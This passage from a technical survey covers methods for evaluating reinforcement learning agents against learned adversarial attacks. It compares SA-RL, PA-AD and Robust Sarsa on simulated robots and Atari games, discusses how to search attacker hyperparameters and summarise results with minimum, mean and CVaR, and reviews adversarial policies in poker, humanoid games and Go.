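If the victim draws its actions at random, the director chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far that way as the budget allows. The implementation uses a weighted sum of the distance moved and the agreement with the chosen direction, rather than strictly enforcing that direction. In Pong, the score stayed between −18 and −20 as the weight varied from 0.2 to 5. For robots, the director chooses a target action, and the actor brings the victim's action as close to that target as possible. After each step, the director receives −r and learns from it as in SA-RL.

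PA-AD considers only the largest possible change to the victim's policy in each direction, and Sun and colleagues prove that this restriction does not exclude the strongest attack in a finite MDP. If an attacker changes the victim's action probabilities in one state along a straight line, the victim's value rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same. The lowest value is therefore at one end of the line, either at the unattacked policy or at the farthest point within the budget.

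The proof doesn't cover continuous actions, but the robot version also loses nothing in principle if the actor solves its own problem exactly, since the director can request any action that some allowed observation would produce. In the robot experiments, the actor takes only one gradient sign step, which moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, so it reaches only corners of the box. By training with this actor, the director can learn which instructions do the most damage in practice, but it can't make the actor produce observations that one sign step never reaches.

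PA-AD needs the victim's weights, which a developer testing its own agent has, but its director has far less to learn than SA-RL's adversary. In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions, while SA-RL's adversary must choose a value for every pixel.

### The 2021 comparison

Zhang and colleagues compared SA-RL with five earlier attacks on four simulated robots. They trained 21 agents with each method, ranked them by robustness to the random, critic, MAD and Robust Sarsa attacks, and tested the median agent. Because the ranking left out SA-RL, the chosen agent may not be the median under that attack.

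The table shows their results for MAD, Robust Sarsa and SA-RL, along with the PA-AD results that Sun and colleagues added later in 2021. Each result under attack is an average over 50 episodes, with its standard deviation. For the learned attacks, the table gives the lowest average across many settings: 30 value functions for Robust Sarsa, typically 100 to 200 adversaries for SA-RL, and 50 for PA-AD. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner.

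| Victim | ε | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 ± 655 | 794 ± 238 | 636 ± 9 | 160 ± 136 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 0.075 | 3,705 | 2,652 ± 835 | 1,130 ± 42 | 1,076 ± 791 | 856 ± 21 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 ± 1,271 | 1,336 ± 654 | 1,086 ± 516 | 804 ± 130 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 0.05 | 4,487 | 3,668 ± 1,789 | 3,808 ± 138 | 2,908 ± 1,136 | 1,042 ± 153 |
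| HalfCheetah, PPO | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 ± 866 | 489 ± 758 | −660 ± 218 | −356 ± 307 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 0.15 | 3,632 | 3,624 ± 23 | 3,283 ± 20 | 3,028 ± 23 | 2,512 ± 16 |
| Ant, PPO | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 ± 828 | 268 ± 227 | −872 ± 436 | −2,580 ± 872 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 0.15 | 4,292 | 4,662 ± 522 | 3,412 ± 1,755 | 2,511 ± 1,117 | −1,296 ± 923 |

SA-RL gave a lower average return than Robust Sarsa for all eight victims, though for the SA-PPO Hopper agent the difference is small compared with the spread across SA-RL episodes. The unprotected HalfCheetah and Ant agents show that a return near zero isn't necessarily the lowest an attack can reach. Robust Sarsa made them stop moving, which left them with a small positive return, while SA-RL made them run in the opposite direction and lose reward. PA-AD later brought Ant's return down to −2,580, though a tester who had seen Robust Sarsa reduce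 it from 5,687 to 268 could easily have concluded that no further damage was possible.

The ranking of the two learned adversaries depends on the victim. On the unprotected HalfCheetah, SA-RL lowered the score by about 300 points more than PA-AD did, a gap several times its standard error. Sun and colleagues also trained a Hopper agent in alternation with a PA-AD adversary, so that the agent learned to withstand it. This agent scored 2,521 under a new PA-AD attack but only 1,529 under SA-RL. Testing a victim with the same kind of adversary it trained against can therefore make it look much more robust than it is.

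SA-RL barely worked in Atari games. Sun and colleagues attacked 13 undefended agents with very small budgets. They gave SA-RL and PA-AD the same number of training steps and tested each attack over 1,000 episodes. Each agent's score under SA-RL was within 10 per cent of its score under random noise. A RoadRunner agent that scored 46,278 without an attack scored 44,725 under random noise, 43,615 under SA-RL and 0 under PA-AD.

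The choice of target strongly affects how much 30-step attacks lower the scores of defended Atari agents. In RoadRunner, a RADIAL-DQN agent scored 39,102 without an attack. Under attacks at 3/255, it scored 39,866 when the attack aimed for the lowest Q-value, 18,994 when the attack maximised the change in the policy, 9,808 when it made the preferred action less likely, and 1,366 when PA-AD's director chose the target.

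Tests with thousands of attackers per victim followed in 2026.

### Why an "optimal" adversary may be far from optimal

Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they apply it to SA-RL, and the word describes the formulation rather than the trained network.

Researchers can measure the shortfall in MountainCar, a small control task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car loses one point per time step until it reaches the top or 200 steps have passed, so the lowest possible return is −200. When Sun and colleagues attacked a DQN victim, SA-RL reduced the return to −128, and PA-AD reduced it to −199.45 with the same number of training steps. Apart from sampling noise, PA-AD's attack gap is at most 0.55 points, and SA-RL's is at least 71.45, the difference between the two returns.

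The observation in MountainCar has only two coordinates, so its size can't explain SA-RL's failure. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of exploration. The victim's reward is the same at every step until the car reaches the top, so the attacker learns only much later whether a perturbation helped. PA-AD has less to explore because its actor considers only the perturbations that change the victim's policy the most.

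If a task has a known lowest possible score, an attack that drives the agent to that score has reached its limit, and no further search is needed to show it. PA-AD brought undefended DQN agents to the lowest possible scores in Pong, RoadRunner and Tutankham. The average return of a simulated robot rarely has such a useful minimum.

Exploration is probably even harder against a robustly trained victim. Random noise did no harm to the SA-PPO agent on Walker2d, so if an SA-RL adversary starts out close to random noise, its early perturbations differ little in effect. The adversary could then fail for lack of useful experience, even if a damaging attack exists.

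An adversary can also get stuck on a poor solution after a promising start. Suppose it has learned to make a robot stop. Small changes to this attack may let the robot move forward again, which reduces the adversary's reward, so training can end there even though a very different attack would make the robot run backwards. The results for Ant fit this explanation, but they don't prove that any particular adversary got stuck this way.

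### Training length and flat curves

Plotting the agent's return under attack over the adversary's training steps shows whether the attack was still improving when training ended. If the curve was still falling, the final value overestimates the agent's return against a fully trained adversary by an unknown amount. A flat curve is harder to interpret.

Sun and colleagues plotted such curves for SA-RL and PA-AD on Ant and on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, averaging over 10 random seeds. An untrained SA-RL adversary behaves like random noise, but an untrained PA-AD adversary already does considerable damage because its actor pushes the victim's policy as far as it can in whatever direction the director chooses. PA-AD also converged faster on both tasks.

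On CartPole, the two attacks ended at the same return, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that both reached the optimum. This agreement is better evidence than either flat curve alone, because the attacks search different spaces and start at different strengths. It isn't proof, since both attacks use reinforcement learning and could miss the same behaviour. CartPole has only four state variables, so a tester could check the result by dividing the state space into small cells and solving the attacker's MDP almost exactly.

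On larger tasks, a curve can level off for reasons unrelated to the worst case. Zhang and colleagues trained some of their adversaries with a learning rate that decreased linearly over training. As the rate approaches zero, the adversary stops changing, so the curve flattens whether or not a better attack exists. To find out if more training would help, the tester has to start a longer run with the schedule stretched to match, rather than add steps to the end of the old schedule.

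The adversary may also become less random during training and stop trying unfamiliar perturbations. Zhang and colleagues used either no bonus for randomness or a small one of 0.003. A flat curve from one such run shows that this adversary has stopped improving, but another run with a different seed or a larger bonus may still find a stronger attack.

Averaging over seeds can hide the strongest adversary. If nine adversaries leave the victim with a return of 4,000 and one reduces it to 1,000, the average is 3,700. The average is useful for comparing how reliably two methods train, but the strongest adversary's result gives a tighter bound on the worst-case return, provided that the tester measures it again on new episodes. Those episodes should run the adversary as in the final test, without the random exploration that affects returns recorded during training.

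Longer training takes a lot of time because the tester has to repeat it for every setting. On a single graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed 1.92 hours to train an SA-RL adversary for Walker2d and 4.88 hours for Ant, compared with 1.46 and 3.76 hours for PA-AD. At that rate, training 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries would take 192 to 384 hours for one Walker2d victim and 488 to 976 hours for one Ant victim. Doubling the training length doubles these times, so the tester has to choose between training each adversary longer and trying more of them.

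An attacker may need more training than the victim did, because it may have more outputs to learn. In Ant, an SA-RL adversary controls 111 observation coordinates, while the victim controls only eight joints. Zhang and colleagues trained their Ant victims for 10 million steps, but Sun and colleagues trained the adversaries in their timing runs for only 5 million.

### Victims with memory

The optimal-adversary result requires a victim that reacts only to its current observation. Many agents also remember earlier ones, often through a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries an internal summary z from one step to the next:

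zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, ŝₜ)

The victim chooses its action from zₜ, which depends on what the attacker showed it earlier, so the same ŝ in the same true state s can lead to different actions. An adversary that sees only s no longer faces an MDP, because the next state also depends on zₜ, which the adversary can't see.

Suppose a robot brakes whenever its current sensor reading differs from the previous one. Its true state stays the same for a while, and the adversary can show it either of two readings. The best attack alternates between them, which makes the robot brake at every step. A deterministic adversary that sees only the true state must always show the same reading, so the robot never brakes. If that adversary chooses at random instead, the robot brakes about half the time.

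The result also holds if the adversary sees both s and the victim's memory z. The adversary's choice of ŝ then determines how the memory changes, so the pair (s, z) forms the state of a new MDP, which has an optimal adversary. A tester with access to the victim's network can pass z to the adversary. Without this access, the adversary has to infer z from the observations it has shown the victim, and also from the victim's actions if the victim remembers them. If the adversary chooses its perturbations at random, it must record them, because it can't work out what the victim saw from the true states alone.

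An adversary without memory is still an allowed attack, so the agent's return against it is an upper bound on the worst-case return. However, it may not be the best attack, even with unlimited training.

Frame stacking can cause the same problem. An Atari agent usually sees the last four frames together. If the adversary can change only the newest frame, the other three still contain its earlier perturbations, and it needs to know what they were. The agent needs no memory beyond the stack it is shown if the adversary can choose new perturbations for all four frames at every step.

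When Zhang and colleagues attacked LSTM victims, they gave the SA-RL adversary an LSTM too, so that it could keep track of the past. Even so, Robust Sarsa lowered the return more than SA-RL did for 4 of 12 LSTM victims, compared with 1 of 16 victims without memory. Most of these differences are within two standard errors, so they are only weak evidence that memory made victims harder for SA-RL to attack.

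PA-AD gives clearer evidence that SA-RL fell short on victims with memory. The most robust agents in Zhang and colleagues' paper combined an LSTM, a smoothness penalty and training in alternation with an SA-RL adversary. Sun and colleagues attacked one such agent on each robot, and PA-AD reduced its reward more than SA-RL did in every case. The Walker2d agent earned 3,663 under SA-RL and 1,224 under PA-AD, while the Ant agent earned 3,765 under SA-RL and 220 under PA-AD. PA-AD's optimality proof assumes a victim without memory, so these lower rewards may not be the worst case either.

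The stronger attack also shrinks the apparent advantage of memory-based agents. On HalfCheetah, the LSTM agent scored 4,806 under Zhang and colleagues' strongest attacks, while the SA-PPO agent, which has no memory, scored 3,028. Under PA-AD, they scored 2,576 and 2,512, a difference well within sampling noise.

Memory can still make an agent more robust. In the grid world, Zhang and colleagues computed a policy with eight internal memory states that earned a nearly perfect reward against the adversary that had trapped the original agent. But they designed this policy for that one adversary, and a new adversary that also sees the policy's memory might trap it in another way. With only eight memory states for each cell, the new adversary's MDP would still be small enough to solve exactly.

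## How many adversaries to train and how to search for them

A learned adversary's strength depends on its training settings, so testers train many adversaries per victim and report the one that does the most damage. Zhang and colleagues used hundreds in 2021. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues used 2,328, and in one case none of 600 adversaries of one kind came within 3,000 points of the damage done by another kind.

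### Why the settings matter

SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries are usually trained with PPO. The tester has to choose learning rates for the adversary's policy and for the network that estimates its future reward, along with several other hyperparameters. The adversary hardly changes before its training steps run out if the learning rate is too low, and each update can undo earlier progress if the rate is too high.

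SA-RL also needs an initial spread for its random outputs. In one version, a squashing function keeps each output between −1 and 1, and the attack then multiplies it by the budget, ε. Andam and colleagues tried initial standard deviations of about 0.37 and 0.14. If the average output starts near zero, the early perturbations are typically about 35 or 13 per cent of the budget. Either may be enough to hurt a fragile victim, but if a victim fails only near the full budget, an adversary with the smaller spread may have almost nothing to learn from.

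Robust Sarsa (RS) has fewer settings, but they matter too. The best weight for its smoothness penalty depends on the victim. The penalty made the attack work on InvertedPendulum but weakened it against ordinary PPO on Humanoid.

### Do strong configurations transfer?

To find out whether one victim's best attacker configurations also work on others, Andam and colleagues trained agents with six defences and attacked each with the same 432 PA-AD configurations. For each defence, they took the 5 per cent of configurations that left the lowest returns, which is about 22. They then compared these sets in pairs using the Jaccard similarity, the number of configurations in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

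J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two sets of 22 that share half their members score 0.33. Two sets picked at random would share about one member and score about 0.03. The measured similarities were low, and the paper concludes that the best configurations do not transfer between defences.

Low similarity could also be due to chance, because the same configuration may produce a strong adversary with one random seed and a weak one with another. A tester could check this by ranking the configurations twice against the same victim, with different seeds. If those rankings also overlapped little, much of the difference between defences would be due to chance. The paper doesn't report this control.

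The overlap also doesn't show how much damage a tester would miss by reusing old settings. If 100 configurations all leave a victim with about the same return, which 22 rank highest is nearly arbitrary. A more direct test would run the configuration that worked best against victim A on victim B, and compare B's return with the lowest found for B.

Under either explanation, a tester shouldn't rely on one configuration that worked elsewhere. The tester should try more settings on each new victim if the settings matter most, or run more seeds if luck matters most.

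### What 2,328 attackers consist of

Andam and colleagues used a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each setting.

| Attack | Values in the grid | Configurations | Attackers | Training steps for each | CPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS | 6 learning rates, 6 smoothness penalties, 4 update rates for the target network | 144 | 432 | 200,000 without the penalty, 1 million with it | 172 |
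| SA-RL | 5 policy and 5 value learning rates, 2 bonuses for randomness, squashing on or off, 2 initial spreads | 200 | 600 | 2 million | 275 |
| PA-AD | 6 policy and 6 value learning rates, 2 activation functions, 3 bonuses for randomness, 2 PPO clip ranges | 432 | 1,296 | 2 million | 935 |
| Total | | 776 | 2,328 | | 1,382 |

The CPU-hours come from Andam and colleagues in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which uses the same grids. Its main text describes every attacker as a different configuration, but the grids contain only 776 combinations, which give 2,328 attackers only if each is trained with three seeds. The appendix mentions three seeds, and *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* gives the PA-AD count as 432 configurations times three.

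*Robust Policy Optimization* claims 6 to 14 times as many configurations as previous evaluations, which it says used 30, 50 or 216 adversaries. It seems to count each seed as a separate configuration, since the ratios fit 1,296 against 216, 600 against 50 and 432 against 30. Without the seeds, the same comparisons give only 2 to 5 times as many.

The search is still very large. Training all the attackers for one victim takes about 4.2 billion steps, roughly 2,000 times the 2 million used to train the victim. Each attacker then plays 1,000 episodes (50 for each of 20 seeds), and the papers report the interquartile mean of the returns. One method in one environment takes 1,382 CPU-hours. Eight methods in three environments took about 33,168 CPU-hours, not counting the extra attacks used to choose which agents to report.

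Selecting victims by how well they withstand attacks may make them look more robust than they are. In *Robust Policy Optimization*, Andam and colleagues discarded agents that did poorly without an attack or against 20 randomly chosen adversaries. They ran the full set of attacks on the rest and reported the training configuration that held up best. Some of these agents may have done best partly because the adversaries trained against them happened to be weak, so new adversaries might do more damage. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by reporting the median of 21 agents.

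### What each kind of attack found

The table gives the lowest return that each kind of attack reached in *Robust Policy Optimization*, and bold marks the lowest in each row. SA-Reg is the smoothness penalty used to train SA-PPO, and Radial applies the RADIAL loss to PPO. SA-ATLA alternates between training the agent and training an SA-RL adversary, and PA-ATLA does the same with a PA-AD adversary. WocaR-RL learns a network that estimates the worst-case value of each action. Advis, the paper's own method, estimates the return under attack by reweighting ordinary training episodes.

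| Environment | Defence | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | SA-Reg | 4,903 | **3,796** | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| | Radial | 4,054 | **4,028** | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| | SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | **343** | 447 |
| | PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 | **1,934** | 2,115 |
| | WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | **−89** | 51 |
| | Advis | 4,781 | 4,119 | 4,282 | **4,111** |
| Hopper, ε = 0.075 | SA-Reg | 3,555 | 1,363 | **1,129** | 1,141 |
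| | Radial | 3,487 | **859** | 888 | 937 |
| | SA-ATLA | 3,261 | **869** | 1,452 | 896 |
| | PA-ATLA | 3,106 | **615** | 772 | 856 |
| | WocaR-RL | 3,317 | **596** | 761 | 727 |
| | Advis | 2,600 | 1,613 | **1,569** | 1,642 |
| Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | **401** | 591 |
| | Radial | 3,114 | **543** | 792 | 824 |
| | SA-ATLA | 6,132 | **222** | 379 | 418 |
| | PA-ATLA | 5,781 | **1,624** | 4,701 | 3,737 |
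| | WocaR-RL | 6,403 | **185** | 257 | 284 |
| | Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | **2,155** | 3,620 |

RS gives the lowest return in 10 of the 18 rows, SA-RL in 7 and PA-AD in 1. RS also uses the least compute, at 12 per cent of the CPU-hours, while PA-AD uses 68 per cent.

The PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d shows most clearly why a tester needs more than one kind of attack. The strongest of 600 SA-RL adversaries reduced its return by 19 per cent, and the strongest of 1,296 PA-AD adversaries reduced it by 35 per cent. A tester who had stopped there would have trained 1,896 adversaries and reported a return of 3,737. RS reduced the return to 1,624, a loss of 72 per cent. The standard deviations are large, at 1,779 under SA-RL and 1,286 under RS, but the 3,077-point difference between the two attacks is too big to be noise over 1,000 episodes. The search within SA-RL may have been thorough, but its result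 was still far from the worst case for the threat model.

RS alone would not have been enough either. On Walker2d, it left Advis with a return 1,034 points higher than SA-RL did. RaC-Mono, a method from *A Unified and Constrained View*, aims to keep each training update from lowering the worst-case return. On Walker2d, PA-AD reduced the RaC-Mono agent's return to 1,603, compared with 2,667 under RS and 3,108 under SA-RL. The paper's table has 24 rows, nine of them repeated from the table above. RS gives the lowest return in 13 rows, SA-RL in 8 and PA-AD in 3.

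These counts differ sharply from the earlier results on eight PPO and SA-PPO victims. Zhang and colleagues found that SA-RL did more damage than RS to all eight, and Sun and colleagues later found the same for PA-AD. The victims, simulator versions and averaging method all differ. Andam and colleagues also tuned RS over 144 configurations, while Zhang and colleagues used 30 value functions.

The PA-AD implementation may also differ. In the appendix of *Robust Policy Optimization*, the actor's formula maximises the change in the victim's action but omits the director's target, which the main text includes. This is probably a misprint, because if the director had no influence, all 432 configurations would be nearly the same attack, yet the paper reports that their results against one agent ranged from harmless to catastrophic.

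On HalfCheetah, the three attacks left the Radial agent with returns within 10 points of each other, and only about 20 points below its return without an attack. This agreement is better evidence of saturation than training many adversaries of one kind would be. RS and PA-AD use the victim's gradients, but SA-RL doesn't, so gradient masking alone can't explain the agreement.

### Grid search or random search

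A grid search can waste effort when only some settings matter. If RS depended only on its learning rate, its 144 configurations would test six learning rates 24 times each. A random search of the same size would test 144 different rates.

Andam and colleagues compared grid search with random search by using the RS attack on PA-ATLA agents, with random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 configurations. They drew learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.005 and target-network update rates between 0.001 and 0.05, evenly on a logarithmic scale. They set the smoothness penalty to zero in one-sixth of draws and otherwise drew it between 0.001 and 1, also on a logarithmic scale. No random search found a stronger attack than the grid search did, though the larger ones came closer.

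This doesn't show that grid search is better, because the grid had many more attempts. If random draws and grid attackers were equally good on average and all the results were independent, each attacker would be equally likely to be the strongest. With 56 random draws and 432 grid attackers, the strongest would be a random draw only 11 per cent of the time. Even if the extra seeds made no difference, so that the grid effectively had just 144 attempts, the figure would be 28 per cent.

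Both searches also covered the same ranges, so neither could find a strong attacker outside them. Nor could either find one that needed a different value for a fixed setting, such as the number of training steps. If the strongest configuration is at the edge of a range, such as the highest or lowest learning rate tried, the tester should extend that range before concluding that the search is complete.

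Andam and colleagues prefer grid search for evaluation because it always tries the same settings, which makes the test easier to reproduce. The results still vary because training an adversary involves randomness.

### How many random draws are enough

If each draw is independent, the chance that at least one of n draws lands in the top share q of the search distribution is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Random draws | Chance of reaching the top 5% | Chance of reaching the top 1% |
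|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 7% |
| 14 | 51% | 13% |
| 28 | 76% | 25% |
| 56 | 94% | 43% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | over 99.9% | 95% |

A tester needs 59 draws for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the strongest 5 per cent of attackers, however many hyperparameters there are. This is why 56 draws can come close to the result of a much larger grid.

However, the top 5 per cent are only the strongest attackers this search can produce. For the PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d, even the strongest SA-RL attacker in the grid left the agent with a return of 4,701. Trying a few dozen RS attackers would have been a better use of time than drawing more SA-RL attackers from the same ranges.

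Testers can also use the formula to choose between more seeds and more configurations. Suppose one configuration in 50 can produce a strong attacker, and does so with half of all seeds. With 144 training runs, trying 144 random configurations once each gives a 76 per cent chance of finding a strong attacker, while trying 48 configurations with three seeds each gives 57 per cent. A tester looking for the strongest attack should therefore try new configurations first and save the extra seeds for the most promising ones.

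To see whether a search was still improving, the tester can plot the expected lowest return against the number of attackers trained. Dodge and colleagues proposed a curve of this kind in *Show Your Work* (2019), for the best score in a search over a model's hyperparameters. To adapt it to attacks, sort the N measured returns from lowest to highest as x₁, x₂, …, x_N. The expected lowest return in n draws from these results, with repeats allowed, is

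E(n) = Σᵢ xᵢ · [((N − i + 1)/N)ⁿ − ((N − i)/N)ⁿ]

The term in brackets is the probability that xᵢ is the lowest return drawn. At n = 1 the curve gives the mean return across all the attackers, and as n grows it falls towards the lowest return found.

Suppose 99 of 100 trained attackers leave the agent with a return of 4,000 and one leaves it with 1,000. If attackers are drawn at random with replacement, the expected lowest return is 3,970 after one draw, 2,815 after 50 and 2,098 after 100. It is still falling steeply at 100 draws, so the search's best result depended on a lucky find and the search should continue.

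A flat curve is less informative, because the curve shows only the lowest return measured so far. If 1 per cent of possible attackers are strong, a search with 100 random draws has a 37 per cent chance of missing them all. The tester would then see a flat curve at a return of 4,000.

When comparing different attacks, it makes sense to plot CPU-hours instead of the number of attackers. The figures in *A Unified and Constrained View* imply about 24 CPU-minutes per attacker for RS, 28 for SA-RL and 43 for PA-AD.

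### Minimum, mean, median and CVaR

Testers can summarise the results for hundreds of attackers in several ways, and the choice can change which victim looks more robust. Suppose a tester attacks two victims with the same 100 attackers. Victim A keeps a return of 4,000 against 95 of them, 2,000 against four and 500 against one. Victim B keeps 3,000 against all of them. Victim A looks more robust by mean return (3,885 versus 3,000) but less robust by lowest return (500 versus 3,000).

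| Measure | Victim A | Victim B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 500 | 3,000 | How much damage does the strongest attacker do? |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1,700 | 3,000 | How much damage do the strongest 5% do on average? |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 3,425 | 3,000 | How much damage do the strongest 20% do on average? |
| Median | 4,000 | 3,000 | What does a typical attacker do? |
| Mean | 3,885 | 3,000 | What can an attacker expect from a random configuration? |

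The agent's lowest average return against any of the trained attackers gives the tightest upper bound on its worst-case return, although picking the lowest of many noisy averages biases the estimate downwards. The mean and median across attackers depend mainly on the attackers that failed. Andam and colleagues saw this when they compared five agents under 432 PA-AD attacks. The agent with the best mean and median failed catastrophically against some of the attackers, while a lower-ranked agent never did.

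CVaR averages an agent's results against the strongest attackers, and the tester chooses what share of attackers to include. On Walker2d, Andam and colleagues found that Advis did better than SA-Reg when they averaged over the strongest 2 per cent of attackers or fewer, and SA-Reg did better for larger shares up to 10 per cent. SA-Reg had a much lower minimum, 401 compared with 2,155 for Advis, but fewer attackers damaged it severely.

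Comparing CVaR with the minimum also shows whether the strongest attacker was an outlier. In a smaller test, the paper used RS to attack agents trained with A3C. The SA-Reg agent on Walker2d had a minimum return of 714, but its average return against the strongest 5 per cent of attackers was 993. For Radial, the two figures were 1,726 and 1,766, so several attackers did almost as much damage as the strongest.

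CVaR depends on which configurations the tester includes. Suppose the tester adds 100 attackers with learning rates too low to learn anything, and each leaves victim A with 4,000. The worst 5 per cent now consists of ten attackers instead of five, and CVaR rises from 1,700 to 2,850, although the victim is no more robust. CVaR figures are therefore comparable only when the victims faced the same search. They also don't give the probability of a real attack, since a determined attacker would use the strongest adversary it found.

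### How other protocols compare

*Robust Policy Optimization* and *A Unified and Constrained View* used the same set of attackers, a much larger set than earlier tests used. By contrast, *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a recent benchmark, includes no learned adversaries. It presents a software library for testing attacks and defences, along with results for six agents in a lunar-landing game and a highway-driving simulator.

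| Evaluation | Learned attackers per victim | Other attacks | Episodes per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 30 RS, typically 100–200 SA-RL | Random, critic, MAD, snooping | 50 |
| Andam and colleagues, 2026 | 432 RS, 600 SA-RL, 1,296 PA-AD | None in the main results | 1,000 |
| Mohan and colleagues, 2026 | None | Fast gradient sign, PGD, JSMA | 120 at each budget |

JSMA changes only the few input coordinates that most affect the victim's output, two at a time by default. All three attacks in RoAd-RL are myopic. The benchmark covers 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, but each agent faces only these three attacks, whatever its defence. The library also offers CVaR but calculates it over episodes, so the result measures how badly the worst episodes go, not how much damage the strongest attackers do.

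Mohan and colleagues describe the highway agents as largely robust. One of them, trained with the SAC algorithm, even scored slightly higher under each attack than without one. But the attacks were weak, and for agents with continuous actions, such as this one, the benchmark limits the total length of the perturbation to ε instead of letting each coordinate change by ε. This limit is much tighter than the usual ε-box, because changing all 25 coordinates by ε would give a perturbation of length 5ε. A random search of 59 RS configurations would test the robustness claim much better. Each attacker took about 24 CPU-minutes in Andam and colleagues' tests, so the search would take about 24 CPU-hours.

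## Trained opponents in games and new attacks after a defence

An attacker who plays against a frozen victim can learn which legal moves the victim handles badly. As with SA-RL, the attacker faces a single-player decision process. The solution to this process is the best response, which is the opponent that gives the victim the lowest average score.

Games also have a reference point that most observation attacks lack. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a perfect player can guarantee some average score v* against anyone. The exploitability of a policy π is how far its worst-case return falls below that score:

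exploitability(π) = v* − J_wc(π)

Against a trained opponent a, the victim's return is J(π, a), which can't be lower than its worst-case return J_wc(π). So v* − J(π, a) is a lower bound on exploitability, and it is too low by the attack gap.

In large games nobody knows v*, but a tester doesn't need it if the agent plays both seats. The result a perfect player can guarantee in one seat is the negative of the result guaranteed in the other, so the two values cancel. The tester can just add what a best response to the agent wins from each seat. This sum is called NashConv, and exploitability is half of it.

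### Checking learned opponents against exact answers

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained opponents with a method called approximate best response (ABR). A neural network learns from games against the frozen victim to suggest moves and predict results. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations. In card games, the search also samples the victim's hidden cards, using the probabilities implied by the victim's policy and past actions.

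Leduc poker and Liar's Dice are small enough for a computer to calculate the best response exactly. ABR uses a neural network, and the table shows how much of the exact NashConv it found. One victim plays at random, and the other learned with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Game | Victim | Exact NashConv | Found by ABR | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
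| Leduc poker | A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |

When a lookup table replaced the network, ABR found 99.6 per cent of the random player's total exploitability in Leduc poker, so the network's approximation caused nearly all of that gap. A tester can't assume the gap stays this small in a game too large to check.

Timbers and colleagues also compared ABR with local best response (LBR) in a much larger poker game, against simple victims whose exploitability they could work out by hand. LBR is an older method that looks only a short way ahead and relies on a hand-written poker rule. Against a player that always calls, ABR found 69 per cent of the exploitability and LBR found 99 per cent. Against a random player, ABR found 99 per cent and LBR found 65 per cent. Each method badly underestimated the exploitability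 of one victim, but the higher of the two figures was almost exact for both victims.

A strong ordinary player is a poor substitute for a trained opponent. In Leduc poker, a near-perfect player won 0.72 per game from the A2C agent, about 30 per cent of what a best response would have won. Such a player plays to avoid being exploited and doesn't adapt to its opponent's mistakes.

In chess, ABR failed for a different reason. It learned to beat a copy of AlphaZero saved after 50,000 training updates, but not copies saved after 100,000 or more. Three separate runs gave similar results. Yet the fully trained program, even with search, couldn't beat the Stockfish engine above level 5, which means that much stronger opponents very probably existed. Timbers and colleagues believe that their attacker never won a game against the later copies and so had nothing to learn from.

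### Better exploration against the same victim

Gleave and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in *Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing each other. In the game YouShallNotPass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A newly trained blocker often won without touching the runner, by lying on the ground in positions that made the runner fall over. The runner learned to beat both this blocker and a normal one after further training against them. But another blocker, trained from scratch against the improved runner, beat it.

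Later work showed that the original attack had also left some of the first victim's weaknesses unused. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, trained blockers with a method called IMAP, which rewards the attacker for reaching unfamiliar situations. The attacker maximises

attack success + τ · coverage

Coverage measures how widely the attacker has explored the states of both players over its whole training. The bonus for a state grows with its distance from the states already visited. The weight τ starts at 1 and shrinks when the attack gets less successful from one update to the next, so that exploration doesn't interfere with winning.

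| Game | Attack success, Gleave and colleagues' method | Attack success, IMAP |
|---|---|---|
| YouShallNotPass | 59.64% | 83.91% |
| KickAndDefend | 47.02% | 56.96% |

In YouShallNotPass, the same runner won 40 per cent of its games under the older attack and 16 per cent under IMAP. The older attack was therefore at least 24 percentage points short of the strongest possible attack. The blocker trained with the older attack collapsed on the ground, while the IMAP blocker learned to intercept the runner. When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of IMAP's bonus that covers the runner's states, the blocker's success rate fell back to about 60 per cent.

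The IMAP paper also cites two other attacks on YouShallNotPass. One, which first trains an imitation of the victim, reached 60 per cent, and the other, which uses the victim's own value function, reached 76 per cent. Both figures come from the attacks' original papers, so differences in set-up may account for part of IMAP's lead.

### New attacks on defended Go programs

The best evidence on what happens after a defence comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learns by playing itself and chooses each move with a tree search. The search is limited to a set number of visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

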